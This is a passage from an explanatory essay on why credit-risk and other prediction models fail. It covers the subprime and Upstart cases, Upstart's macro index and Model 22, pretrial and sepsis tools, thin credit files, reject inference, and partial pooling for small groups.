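The correction also could not have restored the model's ability to tell borrowers apart. The pseudo-R², a rough measure of how well the predictions accounted for who defaulted, was 7% for the 1997–2000 loans, about 3% for 2001 loans and 1% for 2006 loans. Rajan and colleagues calculated the later figures from a new regression of actual defaults on predicted defaults, which already allowed the general level of risk to change.

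The failure of loan default models before the financial crisis has been described as an example of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships estimated from past data can break down when people's incentives change. Using a longer loan history would probably have made the predictions worse, because it would have mixed loans from lenders that interviewed borrowers with loans from lenders that did not. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the crisis had begun.

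### Upstart before and after the stimulus

Upstart is an American company whose models estimate default risk for banks and credit unions, mostly on personal loans. Upstart says its ranking of borrowers stayed accurate and only the general level of defaults changed. In the subprime case, both the model's ranking of borrowers and its estimates of the default rate became less accurate.

Nearly all the evidence on this comes from Upstart, which earns more when lenders and investors trust its estimates. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2022, most of its revenue comes from fees paid by lenders. Institutional investors bought 60% of that year's loans, the lenders that made them kept 30%, and Upstart funded the remaining 10%.

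During the pandemic, the American government sent households large stimulus payments. Dave Girouard, then Upstart's chief executive, writes in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (2022) that default rates on most types of loan fell sharply in 2020 and rose sharply when the stimulus ended in late 2021. A model fitted to ordinary years would have overestimated defaults during the stimulus, and a lender that took the low default rates of those months as normal would have underestimated defaults afterwards.

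Girouard divided the loans made from 2018 to 2021 into quarterly groups. Among those sold to institutional investors, Upstart expected 12 groups to beat their target returns and 5 to fall short. (The period has only 16 quarters, and Girouard doesn't explain the extra group.) Banks had kept loans to safer borrowers, and Upstart expected every group of these to meet or beat its target. An investor with equal amounts in each quarter's loans could expect to earn 9.8% a year before costs, against a target of about 8%. These were internal forecasts from July 2022, when many of the loans still had years to run. Some lenders and investors had already cut back or stopped lending, and Upstart expected its revenue to fall by 25% in the next quarter.

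To defend the model, Girouard presented a table of default rates for almost two million loans, grouped by credit score and Upstart's risk grade. Defaults rose steadily from the best grade to the worst among borrowers with similar credit scores, while credit score made little difference among borrowers with the same grade. This is good evidence that the grades contained information that credit scores lacked. It is weaker evidence that the ranking stayed accurate after the stimulus ended, because the table combines four years of loans and could hide a few bad months. Even a perfect ranking doesn't help an investor who has bought loans at interest rates based on half the true risk.

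If Girouard's account is right, this was close to a label shift, and the correction would have repaired the estimates. But lenders would have needed the base rate for the repayment period. Someone pricing a three-year loan in mid-2021 needed to know how common default would be in 2022 and 2023, which they could not have learned from 2021 applications.

### An index of the economy's effect on defaults

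The company now publishes an estimate of how far the economy is raising or lowering defaults, called the Upstart Macro Index. A reading of 1.0 means the long-run average default rate that the company expects, and 1.25 means that economic conditions are making defaults 25% more common. Upstart (2026) calculates it with models that include the calendar date as a variable, alongside thousands of facts about each borrower and loan. A logistic regression with one extra term shows the idea in a much simpler form:

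log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ + *c*ₜ

The term *c*ₜ has its own value for each month *t*. If borrowers with the same features miss more payments in March than in February, the fitted value for March is higher. To measure the effect of the economy, an analyst can keep the borrowers and loans fixed, change only the date, and see how much the predicted default rate differs.

Such an index would be slow if it relied only on actual defaults, so Upstart's models predict every stage of lateness in each month of a loan and the chance of moving from one stage to the next. A first missed payment counts immediately, three to five months before it would become a default.

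This method can't forecast, because the value of *c*ₜ for each month comes from payments due that month. A lender that prices new loans with the latest value assumes that conditions will stay the same until the borrowers repay. Upstart acknowledges that it can't accurately forecast the economy, and says that when the index rises significantly after a group of loans is made, more of them will typically default than it expected.

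The date term also picks up any other change over time that the other variables don't capture. If applicants became riskier in some unrecorded way, as subprime borrowers apparently did, part of that change would look like an effect of the economy. Upstart says its thousands of variables control adequately for changes in borrowers and loans. That is far more than the handful in the subprime model, but outsiders can't check whether it is enough.

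Upstart (2026) reports that the index rose from 1.49 on 5 October 2026 to 1.53 on 3 November. At 1.53, a group of borrowers with a 10% default rate in normal conditions would have a rate of about 15.3%. The index has been above 1.0 since February 2022, with a peak of 1.68 in January 2024 (Upstart, 2026). Because it has stayed above "normal" for nearly five years, the baseline seems to be as much an assumption as a measurement.

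Recent readings are also uncertain. In May 2026, Upstart (2026) lowered its estimate for March from 1.42 to 1.37, less than a month after its previous monthly release. Since July, the company has revised published readings only to fix errors or reflect major model upgrades, so the public can no longer see how much later payments would change them.

A single index may not fit every borrower either. In the *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Upstart's chief financial officer, Sanjay Datta, put the index at roughly 1.2 to 1.3 for subprime borrowers and "quite a bit higher" for people with credit scores in the low to mid-700s. A pure label shift would produce a small gap in this direction. If it raises a 20% risk by a quarter, to 25%, the odds rise by a third, and no borrower's risk can rise by more than a third. A larger gap would mean that the economy had affected people with good scores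 more and that one correction factor could not fit both groups. Datta gave no figure for the higher group, so the size of the gap is unknown.

### Model 22

In 2025 Upstart had the opposite problem from 2021. In early May it launched Model 22, a new version of its main model. Its executives credited it with much of that spring's rise in the conversion rate, the share of loan enquiries that end in a loan. In the third quarter the conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, even though applications rose by about 30%.

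On the November earnings call, executives said the macro index had risen by almost 0.2 during the quarter before falling back. The model responded by approving fewer people, raising interest rates and offering smaller loans. Girouard said it was "maybe overreacting", and that overreacting was better than underreacting. Paul Gu, then the chief technology officer, attributed part of the response to sampling error, since Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the whole economy. He said the company had since found ways to cut this error by about half. The model also raised rates because borrowers were repaying faster, and a loan that ends early earns less interest to cover losses.

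The company's explanation wasn't entirely consistent. Girouard also said the system had behaved as designed, and Upstart's results announcement (2025) described the platform as "performing exactly as designed". Gu said the company had been "knowingly making a choice" to be more conservative early in the quarter. Loans for the quarter totaled $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies called the explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market.

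If the rise in the index was mostly noise, there was little shift to correct, and the correction caused the error. But the index falling back doesn't prove that the rise was noise, because risk may really have gone up for two months. The rejected applicants can't settle the question, since nobody will ever know whether they would have repaid. A model that required more payments before adjusting would make fewer such errors, but it would also adjust more slowly when a stimulus ended.

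On 7 April 2026 an investor, Anthony Dunn, sued Upstart and four of its executives in a federal court in California. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) alleges that Model 22 frequently overreacted to bad economic news, and that the executives misled investors by overstating its accuracy and its effect on approvals. It also notes that the share price fell 9.7% the day after the November results. The allegations rely heavily on the earnings call, where the executives described "our model" as overreacting but did not name a version.

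The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on securities litigation, described the case as surprising because lending models usually cause trouble by being too generous. Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes it as at least the second such suit over the company's risk models. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse records that in September 2023 a court in Ohio dismissed part of an earlier suit from 2022 and let the rest proceed.

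### Bail reform and sepsis

Many American courts, when deciding whom to release before trial, use tools that estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, argued that tools fitted to cases from before a bail reform would overestimate risk afterwards, because reforms often bring text-message reminders, help with transport and other support. They called these estimates "zombie predictions". They did not measure how far off any particular tool was.

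Later evidence supports their premise that reforms can lower the risk. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, found that clearer summons forms and text reminders in New York City cut missed court dates by 13% to 21%. A 21% cut would lower a defendant's risk from 20% to about 16%. The people in the study faced minor charges, though, and the effect may differ for defendants who might go to jail.

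New Jersey largely replaced cash bail with a risk tool in 2017. The state judiciary reported that the court appearance rate fell from 92.7% in 2014 to 89.4% in 2017, but courts were also releasing more people, so the two figures describe different groups. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had promoted risk tools, withdrew its support for them, mainly out of concern about racial inequality.

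The base-rate correction would work for these tools if reminders lowered every defendant's odds of missing court by the same factor, but reminders probably help people who forget their court dates much more than people who intend to flee. If the two groups have different records, this uneven effect is a concept shift, and a single factor would leave the estimates too high for people who forget and too low for people who intend to flee. Courts learn the new rate faster than lenders because many hearings take place within weeks, but they learn it only for the defendants they release.

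The other example is a model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

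A label shift can't explain the lower AUC, and the base-rate correction would not have fixed it. Part of the gap may come from Epic's different definition of sepsis rather than from a shift between hospitals. Another part may come from features that reflect what doctors already suspect. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture and found that the model did no better than chance. Such features depend on how quickly each hospital's doctors order tests, so the same record can mean a different risk at another hospital.

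As the pandemic spread in spring 2020, the share of patients who set off alerts more than doubled across 24 American hospitals, and the Michigan hospital switched its alerts off that April. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to fit it to their own patients before using it.

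## Why are predictions worse for people with thin records?

A risk model can be inaccurate for someone even when economic conditions stay the same, because their record contains too little information. Suppose careful borrowers miss 1% of their payments and careless ones miss 10%, each time by chance. After 10 payments, 90% of careful borrowers still have a clean record, but so do 35% of careless ones. A clean record is only 2.6 times as common among careful borrowers as among careless ones at that point, but after 100 payments it is nearly 14,000 times as common. A lender who sees only 10 payments has to give everyone with a clean record the same estimate, which is too high for the careful borrowers and too low for the careless ones.

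Lenders have also rejected many applicants with thin files. Nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid, so lenders have fewer outcomes from which to estimate the risk of similar people.

### How many Americans have no credit score

Some records contain so little that credit scoring companies don't produce a score. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, estimated that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in 2010. Kambara and Luce (2025) corrected this widely cited figure to 13.5 million in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*.

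The old data omitted records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the bureau treated people with such records as having none. Few of these records are enough for a score, so correcting this omission mostly moved people from "no record" to "record but no score" and hardly changed the share of adults without a score.

| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
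|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Credit score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

In 2020, about 32 million adults had no credit score. Most of them had a credit record, but it showed no recent activity or too few accounts with enough payment history. This count is based on one commercial scoring model's rules, and another model might score some of these people.

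### Noisier scores for minority and low-income applicants

Many people who do have a credit score have one that predicts poorly. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the anonymised credit files of 50 million Americans. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, on people who applied for a mortgage between 2009 and 2016. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. They inferred race from names and addresses, and used a credit bureau's estimates of income. Errors in grouping people would probably make the measured gaps too small.

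Blattner and Nelson attribute the gaps to noise. A noisy score can be right on average for a group but far off for individuals, in both directions, whereas a biased score is too low or too high for the group on average. Noise also makes a score look badly calibrated, because some people have high scores by luck and default more often than their scores predict, while some with low scores were unlucky and default less often. In a group with noisier scores, the default rate therefore falls more slowly as the score rises. Blattner and Nelson found this flatter relationship among minority and low-income applicants, and showed in simulations that noise alone could produce it.

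### Inferring the risk of rejected applicants

To measure accuracy for all applicants, Blattner and Nelson had to estimate how risky the rejected ones were, because these people never had a mortgage to default on. They did this in two ways.

One method was to look at the applicants' other debts. Blattner and Nelson counted an application as rejected if a mortgage lender had checked the person's credit and no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. This also counts people who changed their minds as rejected. They then checked whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan. Among people who did get a mortgage, default on other debts was closely related to default on the mortgage. Nobody can check whether this also holds for rejected applicants, and the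 method can't be used for people with no other credit, whose files are often the thinnest.

The other approach used the timing of bank inspections. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators examine whether banks lend enough in low- and moderate-income areas, and banks increase this lending shortly before an exam. Exam dates follow a fixed schedule, so they should be unrelated to how risky the applicants are. The extra loans go to people the bank would otherwise have narrowly rejected. Dividing the extra defaults by the extra loans therefore gives the default rate for applicants near the cut-off, which was estimated at 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others.

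These figures do not directly cover applicants far below the cut-off. To include them, Blattner and Nelson built a statistical model of lenders' decisions in which both the true risks and the noise follow normal distributions. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. They also estimated an AUC gap of 5% for minority applicants and 10% for low-income ones, close to the 7% and 9% from the other-debts method. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods rely on different assumptions. The evidence is weaker for low-income applicants because the exams' effect on lending to them was less certain.

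### A poor model or poor information?

Sharing one formula across groups appears to explain little of why credit scores are less accurate for minority applicants. American law forbids the use of race in credit scoring, so one formula has to fit everyone, and it may mostly reflect the majority, who supply most of the data. Blattner and Nelson built their own default models from 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Fitting a separate model for each group did not meaningfully reduce the gap in accuracy, and neither did giving the groups equal weight in a shared model. The separate models used much the same facts in much the same way, so pooling the groups had reduced accuracy very little.

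The contents of the files mattered much more. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. It was 0.82 for people with no past default and 0.72 for those who had once been at least 90 days late. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default.

Blattner and Nelson then sorted applicants into nine types of file, based on thickness, past defaults and whether the file included a mortgage. The overall AUC gap between minority and other applicants was 0.054. Of this, 0.025, or 46%, came from differences between the two groups in how common each type of file was. For low-income applicants, the share was 53%. These shares are approximate, since the AUC of a whole population is not simply an average of the AUCs of its parts.

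The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit reports usually omit, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that first defaults may be harder to predict in these groups because their incomes are less stable. If so, some of the gap would remain even for people with long credit histories.

They also estimated what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone. The approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. For low-income applicants, it would rise by only 0.8 points. Better information reveals bad risks as well as good ones, so it does not always raise approvals much.

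### Would a better model close the gap?

Blattner and Nelson conclude that more advanced prediction technology cannot fix the noise. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, say their results contradict this. They trained a machine-learning model on credit reports from a panel of 1 million American households and compared it with an unnamed, widely used credit score. The model combined a neural network with many decision trees and used 79 facts from each report. Each version learned from one quarter's data and predicted who would fall at least 90 days behind on any debt in a two-year period that began two years later.

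| Group | AUC of credit score | AUC of new model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 0.735 | 0.855 | 0.120 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.041 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 | 0.057 |
| 30 and over | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.048 |
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 | 0.046 |

"Minority" here means living in a zip code where more than half of the residents are Black or Hispanic.

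The new model was more accurate than the credit score for every group, and the gain was largest for the groups for which the score was least accurate. But the new model was still less accurate for those groups than for everyone else. The credit score's AUC was 7% lower for minority borrowers than for other borrowers, the same gap that Blattner and Nelson found, and the new model's AUC was 3% lower.

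The two studies disagree about how much a better model can extract from a thin file. Albanesi and Vamossy call a file thin if it covers less than 10 years or contains fewer than three types of credit, which was true of 89% of people under 30 and 39% of older people. They calculated that if young people had the same mix of thin and thick files as older people, the credit score's AUC for the young would rise by 0.040 and the new model's by 0.014. Thin files therefore seem to have reduced the new model's performance much less. One possible reason is that the new model gives less weight to the length of credit history, which accounts for 8% of the variation in its rankings and reportedly for 15% in ordinary credit scores.

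Blattner and Nelson's tests don't rule this out. They showed that separate models and reweighting don't help, but their own models were only about as accurate as VantageScore, so another model might still do better with the same files. It is unclear why their machine-learning models gained so little. They studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit file. About 8% of that broader sample were already at least 90 days behind on a debt, and those people's defaults are easy to predict. Albanesi and Vamossy also refitted their model every quarter, but they don't know how old the data behind the credit score were.

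A more accurate model does not necessarily favour a disadvantaged group. In Albanesi and Vamossy's full sample, people in minority zip codes rose by an average of 1 percentile in the ranking of borrowers, relative to others, when the new model replaced the credit score. But among people with mortgages, for whom the study had data on race, Black and Hispanic borrowers fell by about 1 percentile.

### Adding education and job history

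If a credit file contains too little information, a lender can look elsewhere. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) studies this with data from Upstart, which uses applicants' education and job history to decide on personal loans. The term "invisible primes" refers to people with low credit scores and short credit histories who are unlikely to default.

The data covered both funded and rejected applications. Di Maggio and colleagues compared Upstart's decisions with those of a "traditional" model, a logistic regression without the additional data, to find out who gained access to credit. Upstart had developed this model in coordination with the CFPB for reports to the regulator. The traditional model would have rejected about 25% of funded borrowers with credit scores below 660 and 70% of those below 640. A simpler model from a large bank would have rejected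 everyone below 660. Thin-file applicants gained the most, along with those with advanced degrees or salaried jobs.

Upstart's model also used a more flexible method than the traditional one. Di Maggio and colleagues separated the effect of the method from that of the additional data by giving the traditional model the same data. About two thirds of the improvement in AUC came from the data and one third from the method. This fits Blattner and Nelson's view that information is the main constraint, but also shows that the choice of model matters.

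Some people would lose out if more lenders used such data. Applicants who would qualify only under the traditional model tended to be older and have longer credit histories, and they were less likely to have a college degree.

Upstart supplied the data, and Carmichael worked there. The paper states that the agreement with the company protected the authors' independence, but Upstart had an interest in the outcome. The comparison was also with models rather than real banks' decisions, so some of the "rejected" borrowers might have found a loan elsewhere.

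Approval decisions can distort this kind of evidence. Among borrowers whom Upstart funded, credit scores below 700 had no relationship with default. This could happen even if those scores predict default well among all applicants. Someone with a score of 620 would get a loan only if the rest of the application was unusually strong, while someone with a score of 690 could get one with a weaker application. Among funded borrowers, the stronger applications can offset the lower scores. Di Maggio and colleagues report similar results for rejected applicants, however, which makes selection less likely to be the whole explanation. They also found that loans to people with low scores were no less profitable than others, although Upstart later expected some groups of its loans to miss their targets.

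### How rejections limit the next model

Lenders usually fit their next model to the loans that the last one let through. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out how outcomes go missing, and with refitting the process becomes a loop:

1. The lender fits a model to past loans and chooses a cut-off.
2. New people apply, and the lender uses the model to estimate their risk.
3. The lender approves those with low enough estimates.
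4. Over the following months and years, it learns which approved applicants default. It learns nothing about whether the rejected ones would have repaid.
5. It adds the new outcomes to its data and returns to step 1.

Suppose 10% of translators default, and a lender rejects any occupation with a default rate above 15%. So far it has lent to 10 translators. There is a 26% chance that at least two of them defaulted, in which case the lender sees a rate of 20% or more and stops lending to translators. It then gets no new outcomes that could show the mistake. If one or none of the 10 defaulted, the lender keeps lending and its estimate improves with each loan. The lender therefore tends to correct estimates that are too low but may never correct those that are too high. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) describes such wrongful rejections as self-reinforcing.

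The rejected applicants also miss a chance to build a credit history. Blattner and Nelson warn that this can perpetuate unequal access to credit, because thin files make it harder to get loans.

Missing outcomes also make it hard to test a model. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending model is for all applicants.

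*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that repeatedly refitted its model to the applicants it had accepted. Tests on past accepted applicants suggested that only 1.4% of the borrowers the model selected would default. When it selected from a representative group of new applicants, 21% defaulted.

Making more loans under the same approval rule would not show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A German bank described in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) received 9,780 loan applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The bank's repayment records are consistent with a default rate among all applicants anywhere from 1.7%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have.

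Any narrower range requires an assumption about the people the lender rejected. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assumes a limit on how much the odds of default can differ between accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded features. Suppose 20% of accepted applicants with a certain kind of file default. If the odds for similar rejected applicants are at most twice as high and at least half as high, between 11% and 33% of them would default. But the factor of two has to come from outside the data on accepted loans.

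### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders often try to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. Whether this can work depends on why the lender rejected them. If the lender used only recorded features, rejected and accepted applicants with identical files have the same risk on average. The lender can estimate that risk where it has accepted enough similar people, but must extrapolate elsewhere. If a loan officer also used information that isn't in the file, rejected applicants may be riskier than accepted applicants with the same recorded features.

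Most studies of reject inference have tested it only on accepted applicants, which doesn't show whether its guesses about rejected applicants were right. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, made a better test possible by approving 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have rejected. Of the borrowers approved at random, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way. Kozodoi and colleagues, several of whom had worked at Monedo, trained models on 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications and tested them on the random sample.

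| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Defaults among those the model would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Assign defaults at an assumed rate within each score band | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Guess outcomes for a small, selected set | 0.817 | 22.1% |

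The last column is an average over policies that accept between 20% and 40% of applicants. The best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues developed, lowered the default rate by less than 2 percentage points. Guessing outcomes for more of the rejected applicants made the results worse, because the errors in the guesses outweighed the benefit of more data. In their simulations, even the best method helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants.

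Reject inference was more useful for testing a model than for training one. Kozodoi and colleagues used existing risk scores to assign likely outcomes to the rejected applicants, and repeated this many times to average out chance. They estimated each model's AUC on accepted and rejected applicants together. The estimate was typically off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 when they used only accepted applicants.

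They estimated the value of both uses for an average loan of $375, assuming that the lender recovers half of what defaulters owe. Better training added about $3 of profit per loan, while better testing added about $29 because it helped the lender choose how many applicants to accept. These figures are calculated from typical American loan terms and are not Monedo's actual profits.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* is more sceptical. It re-examines an earlier attempt at reject inference for the German bank and concludes that the data do not determine what the method is meant to correct. It also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that reject inference can raise a model's accuracy over repeated rounds of training while its recall (the share of true cases it catches) collapses. This is possible because a model can be right about most people and still miss nearly all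 cases of the less common outcome.

A lender can replace some of its guesses about rejected applicants with facts by checking later how those applicants repaid other lenders, as Blattner and Nelson did. This requires keeping data on people it turned away, which raises privacy questions.

### Lending in order to learn

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of applicants, regardless of their scores, and see who repays. This gives an unbiased picture of everyone who applies without assuming anything about why the lender rejected people in the past, but many of the loans will go bad.

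The Monedo sample gives a rough idea of what it costs to lend at random. With a 66% default rate and the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, including interest of about 17%, the lender would lose about $80 per random loan, or about $158,000 on all 1,967 loans. If the sample led to decisions as good as those from the improved testing method, which gained $29 per loan, the lender would recover this loss after about 5,400 more loans. Each mortgage default costs far more, and the lender might wait years for the outcomes.

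Lenders can reduce the cost by being selective. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes approving some applicants just below the cut-off, with limits on how far below it the lender goes and how often. The paper argues that a lender that never does this can end up with a cut-off that is too high and approve too few minority applicants. It also considers options between full approval and rejection. A smaller loan, for instance, would limit the loss and still show whether the applicant repays. Lenders can also be optimistic about applicants whose risk is uncertain, but *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* notes that this leads to more loans to people who default.

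Mansouri calculated which missing outcomes are most worth the cost of obtaining. They are those where the range of possible default rates is wide and knowing the outcome would greatly change the estimate of the model's largest errors. He tested this on LendingClub loans by hiding known outcomes and then revealing some of them. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, starting with those most worth obtaining, removed 61% of the uncertainty in the typical test, compared with 16% when he chose them at random. A lender would have to make the loans to learn their outcomes, whereas Mansouri only had to look them up.

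Choosing which applicants to collect data on matters most for small groups. If translators make up 1% of applicants, a random sample the size of Monedo's would include only about 20 of them, too few to estimate their default rate reliably.

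## Can a model learn about a small group from larger ones?

Suppose a lender has made loans to 200 midwives, and 4 defaulted. Their default rate is 2%, compared with 5% for all borrowers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%. The midwives may be much safer than other borrowers or hardly safer at all.

This is the Wilson interval, which works well for small counts. The simpler textbook formula, 2% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.1% to 3.9% and makes the midwives look clearly safer than average. But if midwives defaulted at 5%, about 1 in 40 samples of 200 midwives would contain 4 or fewer defaults. A lender that looks at 40 occupations, all with a true rate of 5%, should expect about one of them to look this safe by chance.

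### One model, many models or a compromise

The lender can fit one model to all borrowers, fit a separate model to each group, or combine the two. A single model misses whatever is different about midwives. Fitting minimises the average error over all borrowers, and errors on a small group hardly affect that average, as Casas, Mues and Yu (2024) point out in *A Distributionally Robust Optimisation Approach to Fair Credit Scoring*. If midwives default at 2%, the lender may keep charging them for a 5% risk.

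A separate model for the small group can capture the difference, but it can also fit chance variation. Four defaults are too few to estimate one rate well, let alone separate weights for income, debts and late payments.

Even large groups can have this problem. Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, studied loans to small businesses in Brazil, about 200,000 a month from 425 lenders. They fitted one model to each of the five largest banks, one to the remaining lenders together, and one to the whole system. The system-wide model gave each bank its own general level of risk but used the same weights for everything else. They repeated this for eight dates between 2014 and 2017, which gave 48 comparisons.

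On the loans used for fitting, the separate model's predictions correlated more closely with actual defaults in 46 of the 48 comparisons. The separate model also did better in 42 comparisons on held-out loans from the same date, but in only 26 on loans from a year later. The separate models had therefore learned real patterns specific to each bank, but many of those patterns did not last. Most of the differences in correlation were small. The worst cases came from overfitting. At one bank, the correlation fell by more than 40% between the fitted and held-out loans on two of the eight dates.

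Separate models for each group help little when the features predict risk in much the same way in every group, as Blattner and Nelson found for minority mortgage applicants.

### Partial pooling

The compromise is partial pooling, which moves a group's own default rate part of the way towards the overall rate. If *k* of the group's *n* members defaulted and the overall rate is *p*₀, the estimate is:

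(*k* + *m* × *p*₀) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *m* is the weight of the overall rate, measured in imaginary borrowers. With *m* = 300, the lender adds 300 imaginary borrowers, 15 of whom default, to the 200 real midwives. The estimate is (4 + 15) / (200 + 300) = 3.8%, with a 95% interval from about 2.3% to 5.6%. The midwives' own default rate has 40% of the weight in this estimate, because they are 200 of the 500 borrowers. With 20,000 midwives and the same 2% default rate, the estimate would be 2.04%.

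The lender can learn *m* from how much the groups differ. Suppose it has lent to 200 people in each of many occupations, and the average default rate is 5%. If every occupation had the same risk, chance alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of 1.54 percentage points. The lender observes 1.99 points. Variances add up, so the true rates have a standard deviation of √(1.99² − 1.54²) = 1.26 points. In the usual model, where the true rates follow a beta distribution with standard deviation τ, the weight is:

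*m* = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / τ² − 1

With τ = 0.0126, *m* is about 300. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, *m* would be about 52 and the midwives' estimate would be 2.6%. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, *m* would be about 1,900 and the estimate 4.7%.

The next table shows the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points) of the three approaches when *m* is 300.

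| Borrowers in each occupation | Same rate for everyone | Each occupation's own rate | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.26 | 4.87 | 1.22 |
| 200 | 1.26 | 1.54 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 1.26 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Partial pooling has the smallest error on average, but not for every occupation. If the true default rate for midwives is 2%, the estimate from 200 of them will usually be too high, because most of it comes from people in riskier jobs. The lender accepts this error in exchange for smaller errors for other occupations.

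The estimate also depends on which groups the lender pools. If it pooled midwives only with other health workers, who default at 3%, and *m* were still 300, the estimate would be 2.6% instead of 3.8%. This is the reference-class problem again, and 200 borrowers are too few to show which pool is the right one.

In practice, the lender would usually pool towards the risk that a model predicts from midwives' files, not towards the overall default rate. A logistic regression can do this with an extra term *u* for each group, like the term for each month in the simplified version of Upstart's index. The fitting procedure assumes that the values of *u* are normally distributed around zero and estimates their spread from the data. Small groups get values close to zero unless their outcomes are extreme. The weights can vary between groups in the same way, but this takes more data.

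A neural network can also borrow from a larger group. In *Credit Risk Modeling Using Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation*, Suryanto, Mahidadia and colleagues (2022) trained a network on LendingClub's credit-card and debt-consolidation loans, then kept some of its layers and retrained the rest on the much smaller set of small-business loans. They tried keeping different numbers of layers. Borrowing improved accuracy slightly. Four of the five researchers worked for a company that had used the approach on a client's data. The paper mentions "negative transfer", where borrowing from another group makes predictions worse, but leaves it for future study.

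### A group with no past borrowers

If the lender has never lent to a midwife, *k* and *n* are zero and the formula gives the overall rate of 5%. How uncertain this estimate is depends on how many other occupations the lender has seen and how much they differ. Suppose it has lent to so many people in each of *J* occupations that it knows every rate almost exactly. The rates average 5% and have a standard deviation of 1.26 points. An approximate 95% range for a new occupation is:

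5 ± *t* × 1.26 × √(1 + 1/*J*)

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t distribution and falls towards 1.96 as *J* grows.

| Occupations observed | 95% range for a new one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% to 11.3% |
| 5 | 1.2% to 8.8% |
| 40 | 2.4% to 7.6% |
| Unlimited | 2.5% to 7.5% |

Another million borrowers from the same three occupations would not narrow the first range. Similarly, ten million American loans made and repaid between 2012 and 2019 provide almost no evidence about how much a recession raises defaults, because the US had no recession in those years.

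With few groups, it is also hard to tell whether they differ at all. In the earlier example with 200 borrowers per occupation, about a third of the time a lender with only five occupations would see no more variation than chance produces. The lender would then conclude that all occupations have the same risk, and would be far too confident about the risk of a new one. With 40 occupations, this would rarely happen.

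These ranges assume that the new occupation is like a random draw from the same pool as the old ones. If all the old occupations are salaried and the new one is seasonal, the range can be much too narrow.

### Calibration within many groups at once

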